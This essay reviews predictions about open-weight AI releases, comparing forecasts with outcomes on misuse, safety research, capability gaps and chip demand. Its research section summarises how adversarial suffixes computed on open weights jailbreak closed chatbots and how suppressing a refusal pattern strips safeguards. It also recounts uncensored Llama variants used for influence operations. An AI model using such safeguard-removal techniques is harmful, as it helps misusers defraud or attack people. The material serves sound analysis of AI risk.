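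Business models best explain why companies that had all seen DeepSeek's success behaved differently. Alibaba rents out servers, and Baidu makes AI chips and the software that runs on them, so both can profit when others use a free model. ByteDance makes its money from apps and has published only selected components, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026). Its chatbot Doubao passed 100 million daily users in December 2025 without an open flagship model. Moonshot was short of computing power. Krywko reports that it stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching K3, and that open weights would let other companies' machines handle the demand. Moonshot had already promised the weights when it stopped taking subscribers, so the surge in customers did not prompt the decision, though the company may have anticipated the surge.

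DeepSeek's example still explains the timing, because Baidu already had its chips and its cloud business in 2024 but published nothing on Hugging Face that year.

### When competition closed models

Competition has also pushed developers to release less. In March 2023, less than two weeks after LLaMA leaked, OpenAI launched GPT-4 and withheld even its size and design, citing competition as well as safety. Mistral, Meta and Alibaba, which had all published earlier models, each later withheld a flagship, probably mainly to protect sales.

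Open-weight rivals can lead a developer to restrict its closed models further. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that others were trying to distil its Claude models on an industrial scale, months after American officials had accused Chinese developers of the practice. According to Zhou, Anthropic responded by stopping customers from editing the record of a conversation, banning tens of thousands of accounts and cutting the amount of reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. It acknowledged that the new limits could also disrupt legitimate customers' work.

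## What was predicted and what happened

Few predictions about these releases included a date or a measure of success, so judging them takes some interpretation. The table covers seven of the most important. A prediction counts as early if it came true, but later and with better models than the forecaster had in mind.

| Forecast | Who and when | What would count as success | Evidence to late 2026 | Verdict |
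|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 would help people produce deceptive and abusive text at scale | OpenAI, Feb 2019 | Real campaigns using GPT-2 or a similar model | A harmless demonstration in 2019; known campaigns mostly used much stronger models | Early |
| LLaMA would bring floods of personalised spam and phishing | Jeffrey Ladish, March 2023 | Large-scale fraud traced to LLaMA or its descendants | Fraudsters use AI, but investigators can rarely name the model | Unproven |
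| Open-source developers could overtake Google and OpenAI | A Google engineer, May 2023 | An open-weight model leads | The best one is about three months behind | Not so far |
| Openness makes models safer | Mark Zuckerberg, 2023 and July 2024 | Outsiders find flaws, and users are safer as a result | Research gained a lot; users can still remove safeguards | Half right |
| Openness would give America a lasting lead | Zuckerberg, July 2024 | America leads because of its open models | America leads with closed models; China leads in open ones | Mostly wrong |
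| DeepSeek's cheap training would cut demand for chips | Investors, Jan 2025 | Nvidia's sales stall or fall | Quarterly sales nearly tripled | Wrong |
| gpt-oss would add little risk | OpenAI, Aug 2025 | Equally capable open models exist, and no serious harm involves gpt-oss | Stronger open models exist; no serious case is known | Probably right |

### OpenAI's warning about GPT-2

One person tried a predicted misuse within months. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance and submitted them to a US government website. They made up more than half of all the comments it received. Zelikman had worried about this kind of fake public opinion, but Weiss was testing the website and meant no harm. He then told officials and withdrew the comments.

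The malicious campaigns that came to light used later models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its services for tasks such as writing posts and comments. It said none of them had gained a much larger audience by using its services.

In *Import AI 375* (2024), Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, reviewed the company's warning. He concluded that every misuse OpenAI had listed did happen, though mostly with much better models released much later, and that the effects had so far been less serious than he expected. The most disruptive use, filling the web with poor text to make money, was not on OpenAI's list.

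Clark thought OpenAI had gone wrong by imagining what a malicious group as skilled as itself would do, when very few such groups exist. Misuse spread once products like ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. If he is right, a simple website helped ordinary misusers more than any published weights had by then.

He also suspected that the staged release had backfired by provoking people to copy GPT-2 to prove OpenAI wrong. That explanation fits the Brown University students, who argued that delaying release would not stop misuse. It fits Grover less well, because its makers wanted to build a detector.

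Clark concluded from this that people in AI can often foresee a type of harm but are poor at predicting when it will come and how bad it will be. He had therefore become wary of laws that restrict open models based on such forecasts. But a harm could also arrive sooner than expected, after a developer has published the weights.

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* said that the company had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then expected AI to reach human level in a sudden jump and needed to practise for it. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, called this a rewriting of history. He said that nothing about the release had depended on expecting a sudden jump, and that OpenAI had published the model in steps and learned from each one, much as it says it does now (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead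 accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He feared that the new account would make people demand overwhelming evidence of danger before a company slows down.

OpenAI's 2019 announcement supports Brundage on the main point, since it was about misuse of language models and did not mention a sudden jump. But practice was one of the motives, as Clark said at the time.

### Fraud, propaganda and the models behind them

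Ladish's forecast about LLaMA depended on AI being able to write a convincing message for each victim, and it can. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues with 101 volunteers, 54 per cent of those who received a phishing email researched and written by AI clicked the link. The rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12 per cent for ordinary spam. In December 2024 the FBI warned that fraudsters were using generated text to reach more people and avoid the language mistakes that used to give them away.

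Neither finding shows that LLaMA was responsible. Heiding's team used closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the FBI did not say which models criminals preferred. The model or its developer is known in a few cases, through reports by OpenAI, Anthropic, the security company SlashNext, researchers at Clemson University and Ukraine's computer emergency response team.

| Reported | What people did | Model | How they ran it |
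|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Sold WormGPT, a chatbot for fraudsters | Reportedly GPT-J | Downloaded weights, which the seller offered as a paid service |
| Jan 2024 | Imitated President Biden's voice in calls to voters | ElevenLabs' voice model | Hosted service |
| Feb 2024 | Researched targets and wrote code for state-backed hacking | OpenAI's models | Hosted service |
| Oct 2024 | Ran 686 accounts on X that posted about US elections | OpenAI's models, then a version of Llama 3 without refusals | Hosted service, then an open-weight model |
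| July 2025 | Attacked Ukrainian officials with malware called LameHug | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Open-weight model on Hugging Face's hosted service |
| Aug 2025 | Stole data from at least 17 organisations and demanded ransoms | Claude | Hosted service |

Most of these people used a hosted service for at least part of the work, even though they could have downloaded a model. Hosted models were usually better, and users didn't need their own hardware to run them. LameHug is a mixed case. Anyone can download Qwen, but the attackers called it through Hugging Face, which could have cut them off.

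The accounts on X are the clearest sign of what open weights add. The operators began with OpenAI's models and moved to Dolphin, a version of Llama 3 that other developers had fine-tuned to stop it refusing requests. Why they switched is unknown, but a ban by OpenAI would not have stopped them for long, because they had a substitute that OpenAI could not switch off.

### Why missing evidence is weak evidence

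The table probably exaggerates the share of misuse that involves hosted services. OpenAI and Anthropic found several of these cases by examining their own customers' activity. Nobody can do that for a model running on a private computer, so investigators have to work from the output, which rarely shows what wrote it. The Clemson researchers were lucky that some accounts posted text that identified the model.

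As an invented example, suppose that 20 criminal groups use a hosted model and 20 use a downloaded one, and that investigators have a 50 per cent chance of identifying each group using the hosted model and a 5 per cent chance of identifying each group using the downloaded one. The chance of finding no groups would be about one in a million (0.5^20) for the hosted model and 36 per cent (0.95^20) for the downloaded one. Hearing of no cases would therefore almost rule out 20 groups using the hosted model, but it would be weak evidence against 20 groups using the downloaded one.

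This does not excuse every failed forecast, because harm on the scale that some people feared in 2019 and 2023 would have been visible even if nobody could say which model caused it. Victims report fraud, and social networks notice large numbers of fake accounts. The lack of known cases is fairly good evidence against widespread harm, but poor evidence against steady, small-scale harm or misuse by a capable group that wants to stay hidden.

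### Did gpt-oss add little risk?

OpenAI's forecast about gpt-oss is easier to check because it was partly about what other models people could download. Epoch AI gives gpt-oss-120b 140.8 on its capability index, compared with 142.2 for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 and 145.8 for a Qwen3 reasoning model from July 2025. Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 in April 2026. The index measures general ability, not danger, but by that measure stronger open models were already available when gpt-oss was released.

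Three weeks after the release, the security company ESET reported that it had found ransomware that used gpt-oss-20b to write its own attack scripts. ESET named it PromptLock. The program turned out to be a prototype built by researchers at New York University, and it had no known victims. Still, it showed why criminals might want a small open model, since malware that depends on a company's API stops working when the company closes the account.

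Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 test of a later, more worrying model, the Chinese GLM-5.3. The model studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users in an update. It turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 to produce. We therefore can't infer much about the open models of late 2026 from the correct prediction about gpt-oss.

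### Research that needed the weights

Zuckerberg's claim that openness makes models safer is right about research. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied how the smallest GPT-2 completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To answer "Mary", the model has to work out which name is not repeated. They traced the task to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads by replacing signals inside it and watching how the answer changed, which an API does not let outsiders do.

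Research on open models has also exposed flaws in closed ones. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of Vicuna, an open model, to calculate which meaningless strings of characters would make it comply with a harmful request when added to the request. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, whose weights were private. The companies learned about a weakness that criminals might otherwise have found first.

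A third finding came in 2024, when Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open chat models and found that refusal in each depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. Suppressing that pattern stopped the model from refusing, with little effect on its other abilities. Researchers learned from this how shallow the safeguards were, but everyone also gained a cheaper way to remove them than fine-tuning.

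This work did not make the published copies safer for their users, because developers can apply outsiders' findings only to later versions. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek show that a popular open model could still lag far behind others in resisting jailbreaks.

### How far behind the open models are

The Google engineer's forecast depends on the gap between open and closed models, which shrank most clearly in 2023 and 2024. SemiAnalysis averages four test scores, setting the best result of each period to 100. On this measure, Llama 2 scored 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7, although their MMLU scores were similar. In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1, close to the 95.5 of GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier.

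More recent estimates measure the gap as the time since the best closed models reached the level of the best open one. The main estimates come from Epoch AI, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

| Published | Estimate by | Based on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability index | 3 months |
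| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability index | 4 months |
| Sept 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks models can finish | 4.4 months |
| Oct 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Dec 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis's scores | 93 days |

Epoch AI's first estimate of three months corresponded to about 7 points on its index and the second to 8, which is the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores are uncertain enough that Kimi K2.6's could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159. That range is wider than the gap itself, so the average lag of several models is more reliable than the lag of any one.

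Mozilla used data from METR on how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In its analysis, closed models manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones do, and the length that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. The lag follows from these two figures:

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla also found that the length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This extrapolation is fragile, and Epoch AI's estimate of the gap grew between October 2025 and May 2026.

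The most recent calculation, by Raschka, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. The gap in points had looked tiny six weeks earlier, when Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis gave the model 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. When all the leading models improve quickly, a gap of a few points can amount to months.

The choice of tests matters more than these differences in method. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The lag on private benchmarks is probably closer to what a user would notice, because developers cannot train for those tests. CAISI's estimate of 8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is also within the private range.

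The gap also varies by task. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 led a ranking for building websites and almost tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of command-line work. But Claude Fable 5 was 92 points ahead of K3 in a rating of professional work, enough to win about 63 per cent of direct comparisons. When models had to find several facts in a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41 per cent.

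These estimates leave out unreleased models, so they understate how far ahead the closed laboratories are. Even so, a lag of a few months is short if closed models are meant to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched frontier models within a year or less.

The engineer was therefore right that closed developers would have no large, lasting lead, but open models have not overtaken closed ones. The open models that came closest were built by well-funded companies, not by the independent programmers whose progress with LLaMA had prompted the memo.

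### Openness and American leadership

Zuckerberg expected an open ecosystem to keep America ahead. America is still ahead, but its best models are closed. In Mozilla's ranking of 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four open. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi.

Chinese companies also lead in use. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese developers built seven of those eight. Llama was the obvious candidate for a world standard when Zuckerberg wrote, but Qwen has since passed it in downloads.

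In Zuckerberg's defence, American companies never fully tried open release. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their best models closed, and Meta stopped releasing its own in 2026. A stronger commitment to openness might have kept more developers on American models, but it would also have given Chinese companies better models to build on.

Some predictions of a Chinese victory were also premature. In July, Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". In December the best open-weight model was still about three months behind. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term contest as more about economics than ability, and predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive, automated work.

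### Nvidia after the DeepSeek shock

The investors who sold Nvidia's shares on 27 January 2025 were wrong about demand for chips. Nvidia (2025) reported revenue of $39.3 billion for the quarter that ended the day before the crash. Revenue was $68.1 billion in the same quarter a year later and $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Annual growth was 78 per cent in the first of these quarters and 103 per cent in the last. Sales to China, where DeepSeek is based, do not explain this growth, since Nvidia's forecast in early 2026 assumed it would sell no data-centre processors there.

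Some analysts had predicted this on the day. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* quotes a note from the investment bank Cantor, which rejected the fear that spending on processors had peaked and expected progress in AI to make the industry want "more compute, not less". Demand did rise, as Cantor expected, but the sales figures do not show that DeepSeek's savings caused the increase. American companies were already planning larger data centres and might have bought as many chips without R1.

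Nvidia's share price is a poorer test of the forecast, because it also moves for reasons unrelated to DeepSeek. The company was still worth roughly $2.9 trillion after losing $589 billion in a day, and it was again worth only about $3 trillion on 20 November 2026, although its quarterly sales had almost tripled. The later value was so low because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned eight days earlier over personal relationships. The board reinstated Huang the following Monday, and *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (Hong, 2026) reported that the company's value rose to about $4 trillion that day.
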